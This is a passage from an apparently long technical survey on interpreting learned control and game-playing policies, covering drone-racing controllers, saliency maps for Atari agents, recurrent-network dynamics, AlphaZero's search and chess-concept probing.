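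Izzo and colleagues tried to extend the analysis to a whole flight, a four-metre move to the side. They replaced the linear approximation with a polynomial of up to seventh order, which predicts where the drone will be if it starts slightly off its nominal state. The polynomial covered starting errors of about 0.1 (in metres, metres per second or radians), but the range it covered shrank sharply around the moment of arrival. With 791 terms, it is no easier to read than the network, though an engineer can use it to check that the drone will arrive.

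Averaging gains over many states can also hide what a policy does. In *Mind the Phase*, Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues (2026) studied walking policies for Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. They computed the *effective rank* of the Jacobian, roughly the number of independent ways the actions respond to the inputs. If four patterns of response are equally strong, the effective rank is 4, and if one dominates, it is close to 1. They compared plain networks with networks that had normalization and shortcut connections between layers. Averaged over all states, the two kinds had nearly the same effective rank, at 9.85 and 9.77. But in the networks with normalization and shortcuts, the effective rank was 1.36 higher when at most one foot was on the ground than when three or four were. In the plain networks, it differed by only 0.11 between these situations.

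The networks with the larger difference also moved more smoothly, with about half the joint jitter in simulation and less on the physical robot. Tommaselli and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established a direct link between rank and smoothness. The same design choices could cause both, and the researchers did not change rank alone to test whether it affected jitter.

An engineer can also avoid estimating the gains. In *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026), a network takes only the motion that a simulated character should copy as input and outputs a table of gains for each step. A linear formula with those gains then controls the character, so anyone can print the gains in use. But there are still many gains, and the network that chooses them remains opaque.

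### Mapping the value function

In the minimum-time problem, the value function and the physics together determine the best action. If a little more speed in the positive direction would lengthen the remaining time, the mass should accelerate in the negative direction. Mapping a learned value function therefore seems a natural way to see what a policy steers toward. Geles and colleagues drew such maps for the Zurich league policy.

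Geles and colleagues started from a real overtaking manoeuvre at two vertically stacked gates, where drones fly through the upper gate and then the lower one. At each of four moments, they kept the opponents and the drone's own speed and tilt fixed, moved the drone's position across a vertical plane, and recorded the value the critic assigned to each position. Values were low around the opponents and ahead of them, along the paths they were about to fly. The researchers conclude that the policy reasons about future collisions instead of only reacting to nearby drones, and suggest that it may have learned an implicit model of how the racers interact.

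The maps support a weaker conclusion, because they describe the critic, which doesn't fly the drone. The acting network learned from the critic's estimates, but it may respond to opponents in a cruder or different way. The reward already included penalties for collisions and for coming within 20 centimetres of another drone, so any accurate critic would assign low values near opponents. Simply extrapolating the opponents' motion would also produce the low values ahead of them, because the critic receives each opponent's position and relative velocity.

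Moving the drone while keeping everything else fixed also creates situations that would never occur in a race. Geles and colleagues had to treat the next gate as already passed when the drone was placed beyond it, because the values there would otherwise have been artificially low.

These maps don't yet pass any of the four tests. Geles and colleagues didn't measure whether the maps help people predict the drone's next move or its crashes. They propose the method for inspecting the basis of safety-critical decisions, but doing so would require varying an opponent's position and recording the acting network's commands. If the drone turned away earlier from an opponent on a collision course than from one flying clear at the same distance, that would be direct evidence of anticipation.

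### Saliency maps and the stories people tell from them

A *saliency map* colours each part of a network's input by how much it affects the output. One method computes the map from the same derivatives as linearization. Others blur or cover part of an image and measure how much the output changes. Saliency maps are easy to look at, but viewers tend to supply their own explanations for what they see.

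Researchers have proposed many such explanations for policies that play Atari video games. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found 46 claims, based on saliency maps, about how game-playing policies behave. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of what a policy had learned, but only three of the 46 came with any further experiment. One typical claim was that a policy had noticed a diver on the screen, mistaken it for an enemy and shot at it. Atrey and colleagues point out that it's unclear what observation could show this claim to be false.

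Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations by changing the games themselves. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks, and a tunnel through the wall lets the ball bounce around behind it. Saliency maps are bright around the tunnel, which seems to support a popular explanation that the policy has learned to aim at tunnels. If it had, the bright region should move when the tunnel moves. When they shifted the bricks sideways, the brightness varied with the tunnel's location instead of following the tunnel. Moving the ball and paddle as well didn't restore the pattern.

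In Amidar, a maze game with enemies, the displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, reset it at intervals, replaced it with random numbers or made it count down. These changes lowered the policy's results by different amounts, so the display did affect its play. But the maps looked nearly the same in every version and did not show which change would do the most damage. The third explanation was that enemies become brighter as they get closer, which would suggest that the policy responds to nearby threats. Over 1,000 frames, brightness had no consistent relation to distance, and moving the enemies closer or further away made almost no difference.

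Saliency maps failed the prediction test in all three cases. Atrey and colleagues recommend using them to find hypotheses, which experiments must then test. Their results show that a saliency map is weak evidence for an explanation of a policy's behavior, even when the explanation is plausible and fits the map well. The experiments covered only two games and one standard training method, so they don't show that saliency maps always mislead.

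Saliency can lead to a more useful experiment when a robot's inputs are physical measurements. *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills* (2023) trains a legged robot's policy on nine kinds of feedback, ranks them by the same sort of derivative, then selects which to use for learning the skill. If the ranking is wrong, a policy trained without the low-ranked signals will walk worse. However, this only tests whether the task requires those signals. The new policy may use the remaining ones differently from the original.

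*Glass-Box Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Flow Control* (2026) describes the same gap in controllers of air and liquid flows. In early work on the wake behind a cylinder, the timing of the learned actions matched that of the swirls shed by the cylinder. The controller was probably exploiting the instability that produces the swirls, but researchers could learn little from the timing about how it did so.

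### Recurrent controllers as dynamical systems

The methods described so far treat a policy as a function of its current inputs. A *recurrent* network's output also depends on its *hidden state*, a set of activations that it carries from one step to the next as memory. Researchers can track this state as a moving point and study where it settles.

*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) describes the standard procedure. If F is the rule that turns the hidden state h into the next one, given the input x, a computer searches for states that minimise

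q(h) = ½‖F(h, x) − h‖²

When q is zero, the hidden state doesn't change, so it is a *fixed point*. Linearizing the network there shows whether nearby states move toward the point or away from it. For example, in a network trained to remember whether the last signal was up or down, researchers would look for two stable points, one for each answer. Networks trained separately on the same simple task can have very different weights but the same arrangement of fixed points. Researchers can therefore use the arrangement, rather than the weights, to describe the algorithm.

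*Emergent behavior and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking turbulent plumes* (Singh, van Breugel and colleagues, 2021) applied this kind of analysis to a control task. A simulated insect has to find the source of a smell that reaches it in irregular puffs while the wind changes direction. Its recurrent network has 64 units and receives three numbers, two for the wind and one for the smell. The insect's behaviour falls into three types. When it has smelled something within the past half second, it flies toward the source or skims along the edge of the plume. After about half a second without the smell, it makes large movements, mostly across the wind. After more than a second, it typically spirals or weaves from side to side.

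Singh and colleagues analysed the five best of 14 trained networks. Five to eight combinations of the 64 activations accounted for 90 per cent of their variation. The activations contained a running average of the smell over roughly the last 0.3 seconds. A linear formula could recover this average well (R² of 0.91, where 1 is perfect). The activations also contained the time since the insect last met the smell and a record, less accurate than the running average, of how often it had met the smell over the last two seconds. A separate model predicted the insect's actions 10 to 18 per cent better from these remembered quantities than from current sensory input alone.

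Singh and colleagues found that the hidden state moved through a funnel-shaped region while the insect tracked the plume and around a loop when the insect was lost. Four of the five networks showed this pattern. The researchers found no fixed points. The state took longer to enter the loop after the insect left the plume than to enter the funnel after it returned, so a brief gap in the smell didn't immediately end the tracking.

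This account describes the parts and some of the algorithm, and it partly passes the prediction test. It hasn't passed the control test, because Singh and colleagues didn't change the hidden state to make the insect act lost inside a plume. It may pass the teaching test, because biologists can check whether real insects, like the simulated ones, line up with the shape of the plume instead of flying straight into the current wind. However, that idea came from analysing the flight paths, not from looking inside the network.

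In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found loops in a wider range of agents. Their agents repeated the same maze or video-game level many times and kept their memory between attempts. Once an agent had adapted to the level, its hidden state settled into a closed loop. When the researchers disturbed either the hidden state or the agent's surroundings, the agent soon returned to its loop. To measure this, they ran pairs of nearly identical runs and averaged the logarithm of the factor by which their separation changed at each step. A negative average means that the runs drew closer together. The averages were mostly negative for trained networks and positive for untrained ones.

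The intervention shows that the loops are stable, which makes this stronger evidence than pictures of loops alone. But it does not show what the agents compute. An agent that repeats the same successful route keeps receiving the same inputs, and Li and colleagues explain the loops as a stable network's response to this repetition. They also report that similar behaviours have loops of similar shape, which might help an observer recognise what an agent is doing.

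Findings about periodic tasks need similar caution. *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (2026) reports that a policy for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, has repeating phases that people can interpret. Running is repetitive whatever controls it, so phases in the movement are weak evidence about the network unless the study also separates the network's own structure from the rhythm of running.

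### Steering robot models

A *vision-language-action model* is a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and produces robot movements. These models are general-purpose and don't outperform people at their tasks, but researchers have applied more language-model interpretability tools to them than to racing policies.

One of those tools is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers look at the situations in which a feature is active and name it accordingly, for instance "gripper close to an object". They can then attempt the control test directly by steering the robot with that feature and checking whether it moves as the name suggests. If strengthening a feature for slow movement slows the arm,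 and the arm still picks up the right cup, the name is probably accurate.

*Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) is an early example of this approach. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) describes how Khan and colleagues used sparse autoencoders in 2025 to isolate interpretable steering directions in the model Magma. This gives people at least a partial understanding of the model, since they can use the directions to influence the robot's behaviour.

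It also points out that a sparse autoencoder can learn one feature that responds to an object in the image and another for the same object in the instruction, so a researcher who steers only one leaves the other unchanged. Two newer papers, *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) and *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), try to improve the features themselves. The second uses features with several dimensions. A single number can express how fast an arm moves, but its direction in space needs at least two.

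### Controllers that have beaten champions

No one appears to have published an analysis of the internal activations of any controller that has beaten champions, including Swift, MonoRace, GT Sophy and the Zurich league policy. The value maps by Geles and colleagues come closest, but they show the critic's value estimates, not the controller's activations. People know these controllers mainly through their inputs, rewards and behaviour.

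*SkyDreamer* (2025) goes a little further, though its drone has not beaten champions. Its network maps camera images directly to motor commands and has flown a drone at up to 21 m/s. Another part of the system decodes the network's internal state into physical quantities such as the drone's position and the angle of its camera. An engineer could use these readings to spot a wrong position estimate, the sort of error that caused several of MonoRace's crashes. The readings don't explain why the policy responds to its state estimate as it does.

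MonoRace's policy looks like a good candidate for a full explanation because it has only about ten thousand weights and its inputs have plain physical meanings. Bahnam and colleagues also used ReLUs, simple units that output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. As long as the same units have positive inputs, the whole network is exactly a linear formula with 96 gains, one for each combination of 24 inputs and four motors. An engineer could list these gains for any moment of a flight.

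The formula changes every time a unit switches on or off. The network has 192 such units, which allows 2¹⁹² combinations, or about 6 × 10⁵⁷. Many of these can't occur, and a real flight would meet only a tiny share of them, but even a few hundred would leave the reader with a separate table of 96 gains for each. Izzo and colleagues found that writing out the formula gave little insight even for networks with a single hidden layer, the smallest of which had 402 adjustable numbers.

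The minimum-time law is easy to understand because it has only two regions, and the boundary between them corresponds to the stopping distance. To explain a racing policy this way, researchers would have to group its many local formulas into a few kinds of manoeuvre and find what makes the drone switch between them. The network is small enough for a computer to record every activation during every flight, so this experiment would take little computing.

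## Where the planning happens in superhuman game players

A racing policy turns each state directly into motor commands, so an engineer has no list of rejected alternatives to read. The strongest chess and Go programs produce such a list. Before each move, a search program outside the network tries continuations, counts how often it has tried each one and records estimates of how good the resulting positions are. People can inspect that part of the planning, but the rest happens inside the network.

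Three programs from the AI company DeepMind became the model for later game players. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international Go titles, in March 2016. It had learned from human games and then from self-play, and it used one network to propose moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and used a single network for both jobs. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reports that after three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which applied almost the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). In 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

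### One step of the search

For any position s, the network returns a probability for each legal move and a value v, which runs from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to +1 (a certain win). The search builds a tree of positions from the current one. Each *simulation* starts at the root and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that the tree doesn't yet contain. The network evaluates that position, and the search passes the value back up to every move on the path. At each position along the way, the search picks the move a with the largest

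Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

P(s,a) is the probability the network assigned to the move before any search. N(s,a) counts the simulations that have taken the move from this position, and N(s) is the total for all moves there. Q(s,a) is the average value, for the player to move, of the positions those simulations reached. The designers set the constant c, and a larger c makes the search spend more time on moves it has tried less often. The second term shrinks as the search tries a move more often, while the square root slowly raises it for every other move.

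Suppose a position has three candidate moves, c is 1, and 16 simulations have passed through so far, so √N(s) is 4.

| Move | P | Visits | Q | Second term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.6 × 4 / 11 = 0.22 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.3 × 4 / 6 = 0.20 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.1 × 4 / 2 = 0.20 | 0.50 |

The search tries C next. The network gave C the lowest probability of any move, but C's only simulation so far had a good result. The new simulation goes one move deeper, to an opponent's reply, and the network values the resulting position at −0.10 for the player choosing the move. C's average falls to (0.30 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.10 and its sum to 0.24, so the next simulation goes to B, whose sum is now 0.41. If the new position had been worth +0.50 instead, C would still have the highest sum.

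When the search time runs out, the program can play the move with the most visits. During training, it often picks a move at random, with probability proportional to the move's visits, so that games vary.

### How the search trains the network

Suppose that after 100 simulations A has 30 visits, B has 62 and C has 8. The search now recommends the moves with probabilities π = (0.30, 0.62, 0.08), whereas the network had started from p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Training adjusts the weights to reduce

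(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

together with a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the result of the finished game, +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. If the network had valued the position at 0.1 and the player went on to win, the first term is 0.81. The second part is 1.08 with the old probabilities and falls to its minimum of 0.86 when the network's probabilities match the search's.

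The improved network then guides the search in the next round of games. This works because the search usually finds much better moves than the network proposes, so the network always has a stronger player to imitate. In its three-day run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself, with 1,600 simulations per move. Each round stores some of what the search found in the network's weights, so the network learns to propose moves immediately that it previously needed a search to find. Training therefore shifts planning from the search tree, which people can print, into weights that they can't read.

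### What people can read in the tree

An engineer can print the tree with every visit count, average value and expected reply. This answers some questions about why the program chose one move over another. In the example, the program turned away from C because the opponent had a reply that led to a position worth −0.10. But the tree doesn't show why that position is worth −0.10. A large network produced that number, and finding out how requires looking inside the network.

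By contrast, Silver and colleagues describe the evaluation in the Stockfish that lost to AlphaZero as a weighted sum of features that people had designed, such as the value of the pieces, the pawn structure and the safety of the king. A reader could trace a low score to an exposed king. Chess programs of this kind were already well beyond human level, so a program can play superhuman chess with readable values at the leaves of its search tree. The very best programs no longer use such values, and Stockfish itself has since moved to a neural evaluation.

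The other obstacle to reading a search tree is its size. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, or 4.8 million in the minute it had for each move. A person who looked at each position for ten seconds would need about a year and a half of nonstop reading. People therefore read only the few most-visited lines, which show the play the program predicts but leave out most of the refutations that ruled out the alternatives.

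MuZero, a later DeepMind program, has a search tree that is harder to interpret. AlphaZero is given the rules, so it can compute the exact board after any sequence of moves. MuZero instead searches with a learned model of how the game unfolds, and it is still superhuman at chess, shogi and Go (*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, 2019). A person can still replay its move sequences on a real board, but each position inside the search is a set of activations, which are not guaranteed to describe the board those moves produce.

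### Move 37

The best-known example of an unexplained judgement is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge of the board, and professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. According to Envisioning's *move 37*, a glossary page and not a strong source, AlphaGo's policy network gave the move a probability of about one in ten thousand. That network was first trained to predict human experts' moves, so the figure roughly means that an expert would almost never play there.

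The search can still choose a move with such a low P. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, a personal blog post, reasons that Move 37's action value, the Q in the formula, must have been very high. As an illustration that doesn't use AlphaGo's real settings, suppose c = 1 and the search has run 10,000 simulations. An unvisited move with P = 0.0001 then has a second term of 0.0001 × 100 / 1 = 0.01, about the same as a favourite with P = 0.5 and 5,000 visits. From then on, the low probability hardly matters, and the choice between the two moves depends on how good the positions after them look.

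A log of that search would show how many visits the move received and which replies AlphaGo expected, but not why the move was good. Hassabis (2026) writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that the stone was in exactly the right place about a hundred moves later, and calls this "incredible foresight". A search can't cover a hundred moves of Go in any detail when each turn offers about 300 options. AlphaGo evaluated the distant future with its value network and with *rollouts* (fast, rough games that it played to the end from positions in the tree), both of which produce a number without explaining it.

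The stone's later usefulness is also weaker evidence of foresight than it seems, because AlphaGo chose its next fifty or so moves with the stone already on the board and could favour lines in which it mattered. AlphaGo may have valued the move for its general influence, without representing the particular fight that the stone later decided.

### Playing without the search

To measure how much search adds, researchers can switch it off, let the program play whichever move the network rates highest, and compare the Elo ratings of the two versions. A lead of 200 Elo points corresponds to winning about 75 per cent of games. Without search, AlphaGo Zero reached 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015. With search, it reached 5,185. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates that KataGo, an open-source Go program, plays at the level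 of a weak professional without search and more than 600 points above the best human player with 512 simulations a move. KataGo still loses to certain unusual play.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to build a chess program that plays without search. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds scoring each legal move in every position, which produced about 15 billion scores. They trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict these scores. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted score, without working out the opponent's replies.

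The largest transformer, with 270 million weights, reached a Lichess rating of 2,895 in blitz (fast games) against people, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. In a tournament against other programs, it rated only 2,299. The higher figure doesn't measure its general strength, because ratings depend on the opponents and fast games leave people little time to calculate. The network was also weaker than its teacher, Stockfish, which rated 2,711 in the same tournament at 50 milliseconds a move.

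Ruoss and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source re-creation of AlphaZero. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) gives a similar comparison for a network trained with little computing power. The table shows these results alongside those for Go, but only the AlphaZero and Leela rows use the same scale.

| Program | Network's move choice alone | With search | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
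| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185, at 5 seconds a move | 2,130 |
| KataGo (Go) | about 2,738 | about 4,500, with 512 simulations | about 1,762 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 2,470, with 400 simulations | 693 |
| Leela, T82 network (chess) | 2,292 | 2,858, with 400 simulations | 566 |
| Low-budget network of 2026 (chess) | 1,658 | 3,251, with 100,000 simulations | 1,593 |

By the usual Elo formula, a 566-point lead means that Leela with search would score about 96 per cent against its own network alone. The gap grows with more search, but with diminishing returns. For the low-budget network, the last tenfold increase in search added only 137 Elo points.

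*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest Leela figures. Its network has 191 million weights and treats each of the 64 squares as a separate unit of input. On the scale that Ruoss and colleagues used, the network rates 2,374 when it picks a move in a single pass. It rates 2,466 when the program tries every legal move and keeps the one that leads to the best-valued position, but this is a one-move search outside the network. If 400 simulations raise the new network's rating to at least T82's 2,858, search adds about 480 points or more to its single-pass rating. The complete Leela engine gained over 100 points from the new design and beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments.

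In chess and Go, the superhuman player is the network combined with search. No chess network has been shown to be superhuman without search. A Lichess account that used only Leela's move probabilities held ratings above 2,600, which *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) calls clearly below the best people. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a newer Leela network as grandmaster-level, but the network's 5–0 result against a player rated just over 2,100 can't establish that.

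### What a single pass might contain

Even expert-level play is surprising from a network that chooses each move in a single pass, because many chess moves are good or bad depending on the exact sequence that follows. Giving up the queen, for example, wins if it forces checkmate and loses if the opponent has one good defence. Yet Monroe and colleagues' single-pass network solved 93.5 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles, where a solution counted only if every move in the sequence was right. Memorisation is a poor explanation for such results. The largest transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained solved 95.4 per cent of their puzzles, and only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data.

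These networks may have learned a very large number of patterns that tend to go with good moves, such as a trapped king next to an open file. Or they may look ahead, with some layers working out likely replies and later layers using them to choose the first move. Leela's training encourages look-ahead because, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains, its move probabilities have to match the visit counts of a search. A network that could reproduce part of the search would match them better. But each pass goes through a fixed number of layers, 15 in the Leela network studied there, so the network can't keep extending its calculation as a tree search can.

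A network could choose good moves by recognizing patterns or by looking ahead, so its playing strength can't show which it does. If it relies on patterns, a list of them and their weights might be enough to explain its play. If it looks ahead, people would want to recover the moves it considered, as a small tree read out of the activations. Experiments on one Leela network have found evidence of look-ahead.

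### Long plans without a printable tree

Search is much harder in games where players act in real time or hide information, because the program doesn't know the exact position to search from. Several programs for such games therefore choose moves directly from the network's output, without search, and an observer can see a plan only as the program carries it out.

DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, in which players build an economy and an army on a map they can only partly see. In December 2018 it beat two top professionals, but it played on a single map and used a different interface from human players. The 2019 version ranked above 99.8 per cent of officially ranked players, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025). That is expert-level rather than superhuman, because the remaining 0.2 per cent includes the best players. No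 later program appears to have beaten the best players.

OpenAI Five has a better claim to being superhuman in Dota 2, a game between teams of five, because it beat the reigning world champions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that it later won 99.4 per cent of over 7,000 games against the public, which means it lost a little over 40. Ten of those losses were to the one team mentioned earlier, which suggests that opponents could exploit its weaknesses repeatedly. Nobody has shown that it would keep beating opponents who had time to study it.

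Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a transformer policy for seven days on four graphics processors to play Generals.io, an online strategy game with hidden information. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, and came first in all ten weekly rankings of a two-month trial. The first player had 256 games in which to find a weakness. So, at least in this game, a policy can be superhuman at long-horizon planning without a search tree that people could inspect.

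Stratego programs have gone the other way, from playing without search to playing with it. Each side arranges 40 pieces in secret, in any of more than 10³³ ways. According to *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), DeepMind's DeepNash reached human-expert level without search and ranked third among players on the Gravon games site. Ataraxos, which does search, beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, 2025). Niemeijer had three weeks, earned extra money for each win or draw, and knew that the program wouldn't adapt to him. These conditions made it a harder test than a single match, and Ataraxos can reasonably be called superhuman. It also won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship.

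Before each move, Ataraxos uses a second network to guess where the opponent's hidden pieces might be. It plays out candidate moves under many such guesses, up to 40 turns ahead, using its own policy to move for both sides. Then it averages the value network's scores for the resulting positions and shifts its move probabilities toward the better candidates. An engineer could print the guesses and the simulated games, about a thousand for each move, to see what the program predicted, but the scores for the final positions are again unexplained numbers. The program also chooses its move partly at random, because predictable moves in Stratego reveal a player's hidden pieces.

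## Chess concepts people share with AlphaZero, and ones they can learn from it

When AlphaZero's search reaches a new position, the network returns a score without a reason. A strong human player would explain their judgement using shared concepts, such as an extra pawn, an exposed king, or a knight that can't be driven away. AlphaZero learned only from games against itself, so nobody taught it these concepts. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for them inside the network. The team included Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007.

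### How to probe for a chess concept

A probe needs thousands of labelled examples, so a program must be able to compute the concept for any position. A simple concept is whether the player has both bishops, which is 1 if they do and 0 otherwise. A more complicated one is mobility, which scores how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's. McGrath and colleagues took mobility, king safety, threats, material and other concepts from the hand-written evaluation in Stockfish 8, and added 116 of their own.

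The researchers drew positions from 100,000 human games and removed duplicates. They fitted each probe on up to 100,000 positions and kept another 30,000 for testing. For each position, they recorded the network's activations. The network has 20 blocks, which the researchers count as layers. Each layer produces 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or 16,384 in all.

The probe multiplies each activation z by a weight w and adds up the results:

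g = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₆₃₈₄z₁₆₃₈₄ + b

A computer then looks for the weights that make the following as small as possible, where c is the true value of the concept:

average of (g − c)² + λ · (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

The second part is a penalty, and λ sets its strength. The penalty pushes most of the weights to exactly zero, which makes the probe *sparse* and keeps it simple. A powerful probe might itself compute whether a king is in danger, and its success would then be poor evidence about AlphaZero.

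On the test positions, the researchers scored each probe by

r² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

If guessing the average gives an error of 4 and the probe's error is 1, r² is 0.75. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is the share of correct answers, rescaled so that 50 per cent, the result of guessing, becomes 0 and 100 per cent becomes 1.

As controls, McGrath and colleagues ran the same probes on the raw board description and on the untrained network. They also fitted probes to random labels, and those probes scored zero everywhere. Even before training, a probe can read the number of pieces each side has from every layer, so that number doesn't count as something AlphaZero learned.

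The board position already determines whether a queen can be captured or a king is in check, so the network can only rearrange this information so that a simple formula can read it. If the formula scores higher at layer 10 than on the raw board, the difference measures how much easier the network has made the concept to read. McGrath and colleagues repeated the procedure for each layer and for copies of the network saved during a million training steps, to find where and when each concept became readable.

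### Where and when the concepts appeared

Many human concepts became readable from AlphaZero's activations as it trained. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), a longer preprint of the same work, reports that from 64,000 training steps onwards, a probe on layer 10 predicted Stockfish's total score with an r² above 0.75. Probes for many other concepts followed a similar pattern, scoring low at every layer until about 32,000 steps. After that, their scores rose quickly through the early layers and levelled off by about layer 10.

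Scores for a few concepts, including whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move, kept rising through the whole network. Other concepts never became readable. Many of these concerned pawns, possibly because a sparse probe can't combine information from so many squares. In well-trained networks, the scores for threats and some measures of material peaked in an early layer and then fell sharply. The later layers may have used this information and discarded it, or stored it in a form that can't be recovered with a weighted sum.

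McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score had the largest errors. In 12 of them, the probe's score for White was higher than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can leave out unfinished exchanges because its search always plays them out. AlphaZero's search can stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network's evaluation has to include the coming capture.

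To find out which concepts matter to AlphaZero's own judgement, the researchers predicted the network's value v from the concepts:

v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1. When the only inputs were differences in piece counts, the weights after 128,000 training steps were close to the values that beginners learn, in which a queen is worth nine pawns. With broader concepts, material and space gained weight first, at 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 steps and became important from about 32,000.

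Kramnik gave much the same account after studying games between saved versions of the network, before he had seen the other results. The version at 32,000 training steps beat the one at 16,000 in all 100 games, which he thought was because it valued the pieces more accurately. He thought the version at 64,000 steps was mainly better at king safety, and the one at 128,000 was better at judging which attacks would succeed.

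AlphaZero's opening play developed differently from that of people, however. Nearly all early recorded games begin with the king's pawn moving two squares forward, and people only gradually took up other first moves. AlphaZero started with every first move equally likely and narrowed them down. Its preferences also varied between training runs. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two main replies that many experts consider equally good. Two of four training runs gave one reply a probability of about 90 per cent, and the remaining two gave nearly as much to the other reply. The concept scores were more stable and looked similar when the researchers repeated the analysis on a second run.

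### Whether the network uses what a probe can read

A probe can read information that the network may hardly use. For example, probes could read *imbalance*, a Stockfish score for the particular mix of pieces each side has, in the early layers, but it had almost no weight in predicting AlphaZero's value estimate. A probe may also be reading something that usually accompanies the concept instead of the concept itself. If exposed kings tend to occur in positions with few pawns, a probe for king safety could succeed partly by detecting missing pawns.

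Such concepts are hard to separate by changing the board. Suppose a queen stands between its king and an enemy rook. Moving the queen out of danger would put the king in check, so the experimenter would change two concepts at once. Changing the activations instead of the board avoids this.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried the second approach on AlphaZero. They took puzzles from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection sorted by strategic theme, and found a direction v in the activations for each theme. Then they pushed the activations z in that direction:

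new z = (1 − α)z + αβ(‖z‖/‖v‖)v

The double bars denote a vector's length, and α and β set the size of the change. This change could raise the share of puzzles in which the network's preferred move was correct. It helped most with directions that had also done well on test positions.

This is better evidence that the network uses the concepts than a probe alone, but some of the improvement might come from shrinking the activations. The best value of β was 0.01, so with α at 0.5, the formula halves the original activations and adds a vector only 0.5% of their original length. Shrinking doesn't easily explain why better directions helped more, although that comparison involved different sets of themes. Repeating the test with random directions would show how much of the improvement is due to the concepts.

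### Concepts that fade in deeper layers

Ruoss and colleagues trained a chess transformer with 270 million weights that plays without search, so all its chess knowledge is in the network. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) probed it for six themes from the Strategic Test Suite. They also had strong players label 240 positions from Chess960, where the back-row pieces start in a random order, so memorised openings don't help. The table gives the accuracy of their best type of probe, which they fitted only to standard positions.

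| Theme | Standard chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |
| Kingside pawn advances | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to dislodge) | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Queenside pawn advances | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |

Lomasov and colleagues describe the loss on Chess960 as 10 to 20 per cent, but their results show losses of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across the three types of probe they tried. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of abstract concepts, but the probes may be causing the loss. A probe fitted to standard positions can pick up features that go with a theme only in standard chess, and it will then fail elsewhere even if the network still represents the theme. Probes fitted only to Chess960 positions did no better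 overall, but they had just 40 examples of each theme.

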